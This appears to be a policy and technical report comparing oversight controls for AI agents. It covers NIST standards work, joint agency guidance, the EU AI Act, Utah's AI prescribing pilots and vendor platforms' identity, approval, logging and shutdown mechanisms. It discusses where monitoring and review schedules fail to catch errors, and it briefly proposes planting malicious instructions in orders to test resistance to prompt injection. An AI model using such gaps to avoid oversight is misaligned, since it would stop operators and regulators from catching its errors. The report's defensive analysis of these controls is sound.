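NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, NIST argued that companies will be slow to adopt agents unless they trust the agents and can connect them to other systems.

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes work in three parts. In the first, NIST looks for gaps in existing standards, writes voluntary guidelines for industry and takes part in international standards bodies. The second supports open protocols for agents and includes National Science Foundation funding for the security of open-source projects. The third is research into how agents can prove their identity, along with security tests that buyers could use to compare products.

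The initiative began mostly with requests for input. NIST asked for information on agent security by 9 March and comments on a concept paper about agent identity by 2 April. It also planned listening sessions, starting in April, on what prevents particular industries from adopting AI.

A separate NIST project may eventually give organisations something closer to a checklist. US federal agencies have to use NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system by selecting the relevant controls and explaining how to apply them. In August 2025 NIST proposed a set of overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. For a refund agent, an overlay might explain how to apply the catalogue's control on least privilege, but it would be unlikely to set a dollar limit, because the catalogue leaves such values to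 each organisation.

### The concept paper on agent identity

Booth and colleagues propose reusing existing standards instead of inventing new ones for agents. Their list includes MCP, OAuth and SPIFFE, the naming standard that Google uses for its agents. It also includes three that cover other parts of the job:

- OpenID Connect adds a standard way to confirm who has signed in to OAuth, which mainly handles what a program may access.
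- SCIM creates, updates and removes accounts across many systems. If the retailer retired its refund agent, SCIM could remove the agent's accounts from each system that supports it.
- Next Generation Access Control represents users, data and rules as a connected graph. It can change a rule automatically after an event, so a fraud report could suspend the agent's permission to issue refunds.

These standards cover much of what Microsoft's directory and Google's gateway already do. Booth and colleagues ask industry harder questions: whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to tie an agent's identity to a person's when that person approves something. The last question applies to the $340 refund, where the retailer needs evidence that a particular supervisor approved the payment.

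Another question concerns data that becomes sensitive when combined. An employee may be allowed to see each of several records but not the summary an agent could assemble from them. Ordinary access rules check each record separately, so they would not block the summary.

Booth and colleagues ask how to handle an agent that acts "on behalf of" someone, but they do not separately ask what should happen when that agent passes the work to a second agent, which passes it to a third. Tallam's rule that authority can only shrink at each step is one possible answer, and MCP's maintainers are working on the same problem.

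The proposed project also covers only agents inside an organisation, where the organisation can observe both the agent and the systems it uses. Booth and colleagues leave agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work. The project could therefore help the retailer manage its own refund agent, but it would not settle how Amazon should recognise Meta's Muse.

NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the abstract for a conference talk on 10 November. Galluzzo, who co-wrote the concept paper, was to explain how the responses had shaped a planned demonstration of agent identification, authentication and authorization. The intended result, according to the concept paper, is a practice guide with a working example that NIST builds in its laboratories from commercial products. The guide would show vendors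 one tested way to combine the standards, but they would not have to adopt it. Nine months after the paper appeared, the demonstration was still being planned.

### What the six cyber agencies recommend

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance published on 1 May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, is more directly usable. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes it as the first guidance from the five countries involved that is specifically about agents. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) explains that it addresses organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents. Its intended readers therefore include both platform vendors and their customers.

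The first four rows of the table come from the joint guidance. The shutdown row comes from separate advice that the Directorate published in July 2026.

| Control | What the agencies recommend | What the company still has to decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privilege | No broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems | Whether the refund limit is $200 or $2,000 |
| Identity | Separate keys or certificates for each agent, and a trusted registry | Who runs the registry and which credentials it accepts |
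| Approval | Designers or operators, not the agent, decide when a person must agree | The threshold, the approver and how long an approval lasts |
| Logging | Agents run where they cannot change the logs | Which values to record |
| Shutdown | A way to interrupt or halt an agent during a task | What happens to a payment already in progress |

A company could follow this advice on any of the platforms compared here, but on some, such as Microsoft's, it would have to build the approval step itself.

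The agencies also recommend a cautious rollout, but two summaries of their guidance describe it differently. *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), a short summary, reports that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A&O Shearman's summary describes a progressive approach that starts with lower-risk work. If low-risk work is only the starting point, the retailer could begin with $20 refunds and raise the limit as evidence accumulates, but if agents must always be restricted to it, the retailer probably shouldn't have an agent that can access customers' payment records.

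### The EU AI Act's duties on logs and oversight

The AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for hiring, for assessing whether someone can repay a loan, and as a safety component in certain regulated products. A retailer's agent that refunds customers for broken coffee machines is not on the high-risk list. If the retailer also used an agent to decide which customers may pay in instalments, that agent could be high-risk because it assesses their ability to repay.

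The Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. The provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act does not prescribe a single log format for all agents or specify which values in a tool call a company must record.

The oversight duty requires a provider to build the system so that people can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Appointing a supervisor who can only click "approve" would probably not satisfy the duty.

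The Act calls for oversight that fits the system's risk, autonomy and setting, but it does not generally require a person to approve each action in advance. A lender could have staff approve every refusal, or let an agent decide while trained staff monitor it and step in. Either design might comply, depending on the risk, so two platforms could satisfy the same law with quite different approval gates.

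These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but changes agreed that year delayed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Companies that breach them can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### How Utah makes oversight a condition

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can sign a regulatory mitigation agreement, which the *Utah Code* defines as permission to use AI despite a law or rule that might impede it. The agency that regulates the profession must also sign. For prescribing, that agency is the state's Division of Professional Licensing.

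Under such an agreement, the state promises not to enforce certain licensing rules against one company for one described service. In return, the company must follow the attached safety plan. If it prescribes a drug outside the agreed list, it loses that protection and the state can penalise it. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) notes that the protection covers only state administrative enforcement. Federal law still applies, and an injured patient can still sue.

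The office can end an agreement at any time and for any reason. This ends the company's permission and legal protection but does not switch off the software, so an AI system could still send a prescription a minute later.

### Doctronic's prescription renewals

Utah signed its first agreement on prescription renewals in October 2025 with Doctronic, a company whose AI answers health questions and connects patients with doctors. The service launched in January 2026. It renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written, from a list of nearly 200 common medicines. It cannot start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, a category that includes many addictive drugs.

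According to Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a renewal works as follows:

1. The patient proves their identity through an outside verification service.
2. The patient photographs the old prescription label or the pill bottle. The software matches the name and reads the medicine and dose.
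3. The software checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, for a more recent prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, the case goes to a physician.
4. The AI asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests the patient should have had.
5. The AI approves the renewal or refers the case to a physician.
6. The prescription goes to a pharmacy, labelled as coming from an AI system. The pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic physician before dispensing anything.

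The third step uses a source that neither the patient nor the model controls. This avoids the weakness in AWS's refund example, where the model supplies the order date that the rule checks. In the sixth step, another organisation still has to do a check, so the medicine doesn't automatically reach the patient if Doctronic's software makes a mistake.

The agreement reduces physician review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician had to approve each renewal before it went to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians would review every decision afterwards. They would then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Doctronic has to log every decision point and send the state monthly reports on approvals, refusals and how often physicians agreed with the AI.

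The state later changed the count so that each group of medicines must now reach 250 prescriptions separately before it can advance, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Under the original count, 250 patients who mostly took blood pressure tablets could have ended advance review for blood thinners too, even if physicians had checked very few blood thinner prescriptions. The state also removed two drugs from the list, butalbital for headaches and flecainide for irregular heartbeats.

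### The medical board's objection and the first results

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that a renewal requires clinical judgement, because a physician may need to adjust the dose or notice a new drug interaction. The board learned of the agreement only after it was signed.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that a physician was still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. This answered the immediate worry well, but it did not address the board's objection to the later phases, in which the AI would send renewals before a physician saw them.

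Results from the first five months partly support both sides. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9%, they wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. They also considered 31% of the AI's referrals too cautious.

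Slides from the State of Utah describe the risk in the 9% of cases with disagreement as generally mild, so that figure is not an estimate of how many patients would have been harmed. The slides also report that physicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. But asking for a missing laboratory result is part of the judgement the board wanted to protect, and after the first phase some of those patients would receive the medicine before anyone asked for the result.

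Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. Its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* also disclosed that outside testers who attacked the system had found possible vulnerabilities. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and blocked controlled substances. Because its judgment about harm covers typical users rather than attackers, the fixed list of medicines is the more reassuring protection.

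### Nolla Health's acne prescriptions

Nolla Health's pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, lets an AI system start acne treatment. A patient photographs their face from five angles and answers questions about their health. The system scores the acne's severity and chooses from eight topical medicines. It cannot prescribe pills, and it must block or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or whose acne is severe.

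Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, argues that the acne treatments carry little risk, since the likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, doubts that AI can meet the standard for practising medicine on its own. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports both views, and also that Nolla met the medical board before the state approved the pilot and that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

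The state's terms require two physicians to approve each prescription for Nolla's first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 400 patients, the AI sends prescriptions directly and physicians review all of them weekly. After the 500th patient, physicians check a sample of at least 10% every month.

To move to the next stage, Nolla must reach the count, physicians must have agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time, and the AI must not have missed any "hard stop", a condition that requires it to refer the patient. The office must also approve the change. If there is a severe adverse event, data breach or critical failure, Nolla must report it within 24 hours and return to having physicians review every prescription.

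The table compares Nolla with Doctronic and with Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines. The terms for Legion come from the Utah Department of Commerce.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the AI may prescribe | Renewals of nearly 200 common medicines | Renewals of non-controlled psychiatric medicines | New prescriptions and renewals for acne treatments applied to the skin |
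| Physician approves first | 250 prescriptions in each medicine group (originally 250 patients) | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews all afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
| Later checks | 5–10% each month | Random sample each month | At least 10% each month |
| Agreement with physicians | Measured, but the agreement sets no minimum | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95% |

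The state sets a lower minimum agreement rate for Nolla than for Legion, which makes sense if a wrong acne cream does less harm than a wrong psychiatric medicine. Doctronic's 91% would fall below both minimums if all three companies measure agreement the same way. Oddly, the pilot with the broadest list of medicines, including blood thinners, has no minimum rate in its agreement with the state, though the office can still refuse to let it advance.

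### How much the checks can detect

Nolla's requirement for no missed hard stops is a stricter test when more patients should trigger one. If only three of the first 100 are pregnant or otherwise ineligible, the software can pass by catching three cases. A test with invented patients could cover many more. The state has added something similar to its October programme, in which outside evaluators will examine records of decisions and try to make the safeguards fail (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

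The monthly sample is better at finding common mistakes than rare ones. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five are wrong. A random 10% sample would include none of the five about 59% of the time. A sample with no errors is therefore weak evidence that all the month's prescriptions were correct, though complaints from patients and referrals from pharmacists might reveal some of the mistakes.

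Michelle Mello, a Stanford researcher cited by TechTarget, warns that vendors may substantially change a tool after its approval without facing the same scrutiny again. If Nolla replaced its underlying model after 600 patients, the agreement rate from the first 100 would describe the old system. A careful schedule would return the new version to advance review, at least briefly.

### What a platform would need to run such a schedule

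The refund rule sorts actions by their size, so a $340 refund waits for a supervisor however well the agent has performed. Utah's schedule sorts them mainly by the agent's record. In simplified form, Nolla's version might look like this:

```
if patient meets a hard stop:
    refer to a physician
else if phase == 1:
    hold until two physicians approve
else if phase == 2:
    send, and add to this week's review
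else:
    send, and add to the pool for this month's sample
```

Advance approval in phase 1 is the easiest part to reproduce. The methods that could hold the $340 refund until a supervisor approves it could also hold a prescription until two physicians approve it, though the company would have to make sure both had agreed.

Reviewing actions afterwards is less common in these systems. Neither Amazon's Cedar nor Claude Code's rules can return a result that allows an action and requires a physician to check it within a week. A company would have to build a review queue with deadlines and decide what happens if nobody completes a review. For example, it might stop new prescriptions until the physicians catch up.

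The platform would also need to keep a count for months. Amazon's temporal policies cover only one session, so they could not be used to detect the 101st patient. Salesforce can count records over any period, but someone still has to define what to count. Doctronic's agreement originally counted patients, but its revised terms count prescriptions, and one patient may receive several.

The phase setting needs protection because the customer's own administrator has the highest authority in most business software, so someone at Nolla could change it from 1 to 2. Utah deals with this through the agreement and its audits. A technical solution would be for the office to sign each change with a cryptographic key, without which the software would not advance to the next phase. This resembles an approval gate, except that the approver works for the regulator and approves a level of autonomy instead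 of one action.

A pilot must be able to return to full review faster than it advances to the next phase. If the AI's permission to send prescriptions were in a Microsoft Entra token, removing the permission might not take effect until the token expired, so the system that sends prescriptions would have to check the current phase each time. It should also hold any queued prescriptions, since a fault that caused an adverse event in one case may also affect the next.

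A retailer could use the same schedule for its refund agent. A supervisor might approve the first 100 refunds of any size, review the next 400 after they are issued, and then check a sample of later refunds up to $200. Larger refunds would still need approval first. The retailer could build this on Salesforce with refund records, an approval process and a report that selects the sample. It would take more work on Amazon's or Microsoft's platform, because the history and the reviewers' decisions would have to come from another system.

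## Where the designs agree and where they differ

The oversight of Doctronic, Legion Health and Nolla is fairly easy to compare because one state office wrote the terms for all three. Platform vendors' controls are harder to compare because each vendor describes them in its own words. Three studies published in 2026 attempted this comparison using public information, technical documentation and live demonstrations. None tested the same refund on several platforms, so a retailer can't use them to find out where its $340 refund would wait for a supervisor.

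### Thirty agents and their public documents

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents, including Microsoft's Copilot Studio, Salesforce's Agentforce, ServiceNow's agents, Claude Code and Codex. They chose these from 95 candidates and tried to fill in 45 fields for each, using only information public by 31 December 2025. Thirteen of the 30 are enterprise platforms, 12 are chat applications and five work mainly through a browser or device.

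| What the documents describe | Number of agents |
| --- | --- |
| Support for MCP | 20 of 30 |
| Support for A2A | 6 of 30, all enterprise platforms |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 of 30 |
| Detailed traces of the agent's actions | 10 of 30 |
| A sandbox or virtual machine | 9 of 30 |
| Stable details that let websites recognise the agent | 7 of 30 |
| Options for setting up guardrails, but no sandbox or other containment | 7 of 13 enterprise platforms |

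MCP was common by the end of 2025, but documented containment was not. Agents counted in the same row can still differ in ways the counts don't show. On some enterprise platforms, an operator can stop one agent only by stopping all of them or withdrawing the whole deployment. A retailer on such a platform might have to halt its delivery agent to stop its refund agent.

Approval varies in a similar way. Command-line agents ask before they edit files or run commands, while browser agents tend to ask only at risky steps such as logging in or paying. In Breeze, the agent builder from the marketing software company HubSpot, a new agent's actions require approval by default, but an agent that starts automatically, for example after a change in a database, can run without approval. A checklist that records only whether a platform offers approval would not show this difference.

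The biggest gap is in safety information. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds, such as guardrails, sandboxing and outside testing, and found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries. Enterprise platforms had the largest share of empty entries, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat applications.

An empty entry doesn't prove that the control is missing. Staufer and colleagues use "None found" when they found no information and "None" only when they confirmed that something was absent. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. So nine is best read as the minimum number of agents with sandboxes. The entries could also overstate the controls, because nobody tested whether the documented ones work.

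The Index leaves out agents built for a single domain, so it doesn't cover prescribing. It also leaves out frameworks that require software engineering, which probably excludes Amazon's AgentCore. The Index is also a year old. Microsoft's Agent 365, ServiceNow's kill switch for individual agents and the general release of Amazon's gateway policies all came after its cut-off, so it probably understates what vendors offer today.

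### Four vendors and twenty mechanisms

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) asked which technical controls regulators could use on AI models while people are using them. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms, from counting the text a model processes to shutting off access, using vendor documentation dated 22 May 2026. The review covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in detail and Amazon more lightly. It excluded Microsoft's Azure because Azure's OpenAI service is largely OpenAI's product inside Microsoft's enterprise controls. This is a serious omission for a comparison of agent platforms, because Microsoft differs most from the others in those controls.

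Fifteen of the 20 mechanisms received the top rating, "currently deployable", which means that at least one major provider has the underlying technology in commercial use. A control with this rating may still be incomplete or easy to defeat.

The most useful finding for a buyer concerns output filtering, which checks a model's answers for harmful or forbidden content. All four vendors offer it, in four different forms:

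- **Amazon** sells a filtering layer, Guardrails, that the customer pays for and configures.
- **Anthropic** enforces its usage policy on its own servers. The customer's program receives a notice when the model refuses, and Anthropic can slow, suspend or end a customer's access.
- **OpenAI** provides a free moderation service, but the developer's program has to call it separately.
- **Google** lets customers set blocking thresholds for four categories of harm. It also runs some filters that customers can't change.

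All four platforms could satisfy a contract that required only "output filtering". But an OpenAI customer could forget to call the moderation service, a step Anthropic customers don't have to take. A company that moved from Google to Amazon would have to set up its filtering again, because Google's thresholds aren't settings in Amazon's Guardrails. Ansari concludes that a regulator would need to work out a filtering rule separately for each design.

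The same model can come with different filtering and record-keeping depending on whether a customer buys it directly from its maker or through a cloud provider. Google runs its own check for child abuse images on pictures sent to Anthropic's models through its cloud, in addition to Anthropic's filters. For certain advanced models, Google also keeps prompts and responses for 60 days, whatever the model's maker does.

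Three of the other mechanisms are closer to the refund rule:

All four vendors have some action permissions, but much of the evidence concerns schemas, which specify the form a tool call must take. A schema can require a refund amount to be a number, but it doesn't determine who may approve a $340 refund. For Amazon, Ansari cites the schemas in Bedrock Agents but not AgentCore's Cedar policies, which had been generally available for two months. The comparison therefore omits one of the most precise controls on the market.

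**Sandboxing.** Ansari found a ready-made sandbox only at OpenAI and reports that the other vendors mostly tell customers how to build their own. This probably undercounts the sandboxes available, since the same paper lists usage limits for a code-execution sandbox at Google. Claude Code also has an optional sandbox, though it is a separate product from the developer tools in the study.

**Shutdown.** The documents' shutdown provisions mostly describe how a provider suspends a customer or retires an old model. If Anthropic suspended the retailer's account, the refund agent would stop working, but so would everything else the retailer runs through that account. ServiceNow's kill switch can stop one agent. Both count as an "off switch", but only ServiceNow's would be much use to a retailer with one faulty agent.

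A second person rated seven of the 20 mechanisms, chosen at random, to test whether the ratings were reliable. The two raters agreed on five and differed by one point on the other two. Their weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.74 out of a maximum of 1. Without partial credit, kappa was 0.53. Seven mechanisms are too few for a precise estimate. The finding about filtering doesn't depend on the ratings, and readers can check it in the vendors' documentation.

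### A bank's trial of ten platforms

*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes a trial by a global bank's innovation laboratory. Vendors demonstrated their platforms on three kinds of work: credit risk analysis, answering questions from documents and automating a business process. A panel of technical and business staff scored each platform from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions, for a maximum total of 90.

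| Tier | Platforms | Total score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | H2O.ai, Google, Microsoft, Writer, Letta | 61.7–69.2 |
| 2 | Glean, CrewAI, UiPath | 41.4–43.0 |
| 3 | Portia AI, Squid AI | 32.0–37.0 |

The dimension closest to oversight is "evaluation and explainability", which covers how a platform monitors and explains an agent's behaviour for audit. Its average score of 5.47 was the second lowest of the nine dimensions, ahead of reflection (an agent's ability to find and correct its own mistakes) at 5.30. But the highest average was just 5.98, so this is weak evidence that platforms neglect oversight in particular. Individual platforms' scores on this dimension ranged from 2.33 for Portia AI to 8.44 for H2O.ai, a far wider spread than between the dimension averages.

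Microsoft manages agents mainly through a directory and Google through a gateway. Both scored 7.00 for evaluation and explainability, so a buyer who compares only those scores could easily miss this difference in oversight.

Another problem is that scores on different dimensions rise and fall together very closely. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this, was 0.98 out of a possible 1. A platform's memory and its support for shared protocols are quite different things, so one would expect some platforms to do well on one and badly on the other. Ali and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which an impressive demonstration raised a platform's scores on everything. They also report that the three tiers stayed the same when they gave the dimensions different weights, but this is limited reassurance because changing the weights has little effect when nearly all the scores move together.

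The bank helped vendors prepare their demonstrations, and the panels probably had three to ten people per vendor. The laboratory didn't keep individual scores, so nobody can check how closely the panel members agreed. It didn't test the platforms against attacks either. Of the vendors compared here, only Google and Microsoft took part.

Ali and colleagues propose a better method, in which platforms must first pass tests of access control, audit records, approval rules and resistance to prompt injection. A platform that fails any of these is excluded, however well it scores elsewhere. The refund rule would make a good test. A buyer could request refunds of $150, $340 and $1,500 many times on each platform, plant malicious instructions in some of the orders, and check which refunds were paid.

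### The platforms side by side

Without such a test, the best available comparison comes from the vendors' documentation and independent accounts of it. The last three rows assume that the retailer has set up each platform as the earlier sections suggest.

| | Microsoft | Amazon | Google | Salesforce | ServiceNow | Claude Code and Codex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Identity** | Agent's own identity in the company directory | User or AWS identity behind the call; separate agent identities announced December 2026 | Agent's own identity, with a certificate | Employee's account, or one created for the agent | Person who started the agent, or a fixed account | Developer's own access |
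| **Permission** | Systems the agent may enter | Tools, and the values in each call | Tools and destinations | Records, fields and actions | Roles, which the company can narrow for each agent | Claude Code: rules for actions; Codex: limits on files and networks |
| **Enforcement point** | Directory, then the receiving service | Gateway | Gateway | Business software | Business software, plus a gateway for MCP traffic | Developer's computer |
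| **Approval gate** | Customer builds it; built-in version announced | Customer builds it; a policy can require it | Customer builds it | Approval process on a record | Supervised tool or approval workflow | Prompt to the user, or review by a second model |
| **Record** | Directory logs; agent activity on supported platforms | Gateway decisions and activity traces | Audit logs and activity traces | Business records and agent logs | Agent activity | Session history |
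| **Means of stopping** | Disable the agent or its blueprint | Policy that forbids every tool call | Deny rule at the gateway | Disable the agent | Kill switch for one agent | User interrupts the session |
| **$150: pay** | Retailer's code allows it | Fixed rule allows it | Model should allow it | Flow pays it | Capped tool pays it | Capped tool or retailer's code allows it |
| **$340: wait** | Retailer's code holds it | Gateway refuses it until a workflow returns an approval | Model should deny it until another system confirms approval | Record waits for a supervisor | Tool or workflow waits for a person | Agent waits for its user, unless the retailer redirects the request |
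| **$1,500: refuse** | Retailer's code refuses it | Fixed rule refuses it | Model should deny it | Flow or validation rule refuses it | Capped tool refuses it | Capped tool or retailer's code refuses it |

The next table applies the four levels of agreement to these rows.

| | Same function | Same enforcement point | Same protocol | Same meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Identity** | Partly | No | Partly: OAuth and SPIFFE | No |
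| **Permission** | Yes | No | No shared rule language | No |
| **Check on each action** | Yes | Partly: Amazon and Google | Partly: MCP | No |
| **Approval gate** | Partly | No | No | No |
| **Record** | Yes | No | Partly: OpenTelemetry | No |
| **Means of stopping** | Yes | No | Partly: Shared Signals | No |
| **Refund limits** | Yes, often through the retailer's own code | No | No | Nearly, for single refunds outside the approval band |

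The large cloud vendors agree most on **identity**. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that major developers, including cloud platforms, have independently made agent identity a core part of their products. Google's version is generally available for agents in its Agent Runtime and in preview elsewhere, according to Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM*.

These systems also increasingly accept each other's logins. *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization* (Montenegro, 2026) reports that AgentCore can use Microsoft's Entra to confirm who is calling. Google Cloud says its policy engine can leave access decisions to Okta. A retailer could therefore manage access to several clouds with fewer login systems.

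The platforms differ on whom an agent's identity represents. The same refund might appear under an employee's name on Amazon and under the agent's on Google. Forrester's *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack* points out that no current protocol gives an agent a portable identity, because none was designed to. Products also cover different stages of managing an agent. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, found no single product that handles registering an agent, authorising its actions and holding it accountable for its behaviour.

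Permissions serve the same purpose on every platform, but each vendor divides access differently. Permission to issue refunds could mean permission to enter the refund service on Microsoft, to call a tool with an amount up to $200 on Amazon, or to create a certain type of record on Salesforce. An administrator who copies the permission from one platform to another has to decide again what it should cover.

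**Enforcement points** seem to be moving out of the agent's own code, at least among the cloud vendors. *From Craft to Constitution* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared development kits from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google in October 2025. In OpenAI's AgentKit, developers placed guardrail and approval steps in a visual workflow. In Microsoft's and Google's kits, they mostly wrote the checks in code. All three kits relied on developers to put the checks in the right place. Xu and colleagues were proposing a rival design, so they had a reason to stress this weakness, but their description fits the products of the time.

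Amazon and Google now also check calls at a gateway, which adds protection if a developer forgets a check inside the agent. Only these two vendors agree on this enforcement point, and they check different things there, since Google's ordinary access rules can't be based on the refund amount.

**Approval gates** differ the most. Two platforms' product pages could both list "human approval" even if one requires a supervisor to approve a refund and the other lets the employee who wants the refund approve it.

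**Records** exist on every platform, but they differ in what they cover. A Salesforce record can show who approved a refund, while Microsoft's directory log shows only that the agent obtained access. According to Ansari, Google always logs administrators' changes, but customers have to switch on logs of who accessed data. Vendors differ in how much of a model's reasoning they reveal. Anthropic can return it in full, while OpenAI provides only summaries. Even a full account may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so the tool call is better evidence of what happened to a refund.

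**Stopping** an agent can take longer on some platforms than on others. Amazon's gateway can block the next tool call, whereas an agent disabled in Microsoft's directory may keep working until its token expires. If the refund agent started issuing bad payments every few seconds, the delay could cost the retailer a lot of money.

Platforms' **refund limits** are most alike for the largest and smallest requests. A correctly configured platform should refuse a single $1,500 request and pay a $150 one. Platforms differ more on the $340 refund, which some can hold for approval and others can only refuse. Those that hold it don't all ask the same person.

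Salesforce and Amazon also differ in how they track repeated refunds. Salesforce can total them over any period, but Amazon's running totals cover only one session. The retailer could get the same result on every platform by putting the whole rule in its own refund service, but the results would then match because of the retailer's code, not the vendors' designs.

The designs differ even more when shopping and prescribing are included. Both have limits, approvals and records, but for shopping at Walmart the customer sets the limit, while for prescribing in Utah the amount of approval depends partly on the AI's track record.

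### Claims that the industry is converging

Alenezi makes the broadest published claim, that platforms are moving towards standard controls, and expects agents to adopt shared protocols as web services did. Of the five platforms in that paper, only Salesforce's is also compared here. In Alenezi's summary, Salesforce builds agents around customer records, TrueFoundry sends their traffic through a gateway, ZenML treats them as versioned workflows, LangChain concentrates on tracing what they do, and Kore.ai concentrates on coordinating several at once. The platforms have similar lists of features but put control in different places. Alenezi is right that the platforms are converging on functions, but the paper's evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

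*AGL-1* more carefully describes platforms as converging on gateway controls and identity checks, using Google as the example, but also calls the products fragmented and vendor-specific. The comparison above supports both statements. Amazon and Google are moving towards gateways, and ServiceNow has one for MCP traffic, but Salesforce's main controls and those of a coding agent on a developer's computer don't fit this trend.

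In an article for the news site Forkast, Hayes makes the stronger claim that three efforts are "converging on a unified stack" without formal coordination: NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, the Agentic AI Foundation, and the Agent Control Standard (ACS) of OWASP, a software security non-profit. The three cover different parts of the problem and could fit together, but only ACS deals directly with whether an action may go ahead.

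According to Montenegro, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, ACS defines checkpoints in an agent's work, such as receiving input, calling a tool or starting another agent. At each checkpoint, a policy program returns "allow", "deny" or "modify" before the agent continues. If vendors adopted ACS widely, they would share both an enforcement point and a protocol. But none of the three results pauses the agent until a person approves, so the $340 refund would still need a separate approval system.

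The security company Zenity launched ACS on 27 May 2026. Six days later, Microsoft released its own Agent Control Specification, which has the same initials but different checkpoints and answers. Montenegro takes this as early evidence that vendors will agree on how to confirm an agent's identity but not on how to govern what it does.

Two drafts in one week are weak evidence of a permanent split. Rival protocols can still merge, as IBM's did with A2A, and ACS has since moved from a single company to OWASP, which may make it easier for competitors to accept. A better test, suggested by Montenegro, is whether the main toolkits for building agents include ACS checkpoints as standard. In June 2026, LangGraph, AutoGen and Anthropic's Agent SDK did not include them.

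## Why vendors diverge and what pushes them together

Montenegro blames commercial incentives for the two rival control specifications. Vendors share the formats that agents use to communicate because doing so threatens nobody's business, but they keep control over what agents may do because it helps them retain customers. That is one plausible reason platforms differ. Vendors may also be reusing control systems they already sell, or their software may have limited information when it checks an action. A wrong refund, a wrong prescription and a deleted folder also carry different risks, which may call for different controls.

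### Reuse of existing products

If vendors mainly reuse what they have, each vendor's agent controls should resemble the products it already sold for managing people and software. Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow fit this pattern very well. Microsoft (2025) introduced Agent 365 as "the next evolution of the existing systems that already run your enterprise", and it keeps agent identities in the same directory as staff accounts. Salesforce can hold the $340 refund for approval using a process that predates its agents. ServiceNow gives agents the roles it already gives employees.

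Hinchcliffe (2026) describes a similar pattern at five vendors in *Who Will Control the Enterprise Agentic Workforce?*. Microsoft builds on its workplace software and identity system, Salesforce on customer records and integration tools, and ServiceNow on workflows. AWS and Google build on their cloud infrastructure.

Reuse of existing permission systems explains Amazon's design less well, because AWS already had a permission language for its cloud but used a newer one, Cedar, for AgentCore's policies. Reuse also can't explain the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither had an older business permission system to extend, and their coding agents do the same job, yet Claude Code relies mainly on a second model and Codex on a sandbox.

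### The information available to each check

A check can use only the information it receives. If this explains the differences between platforms, they should offer dollar limits only where the check receives the amount, and a vendor that gives its check more information should be able to offer new kinds of rules.

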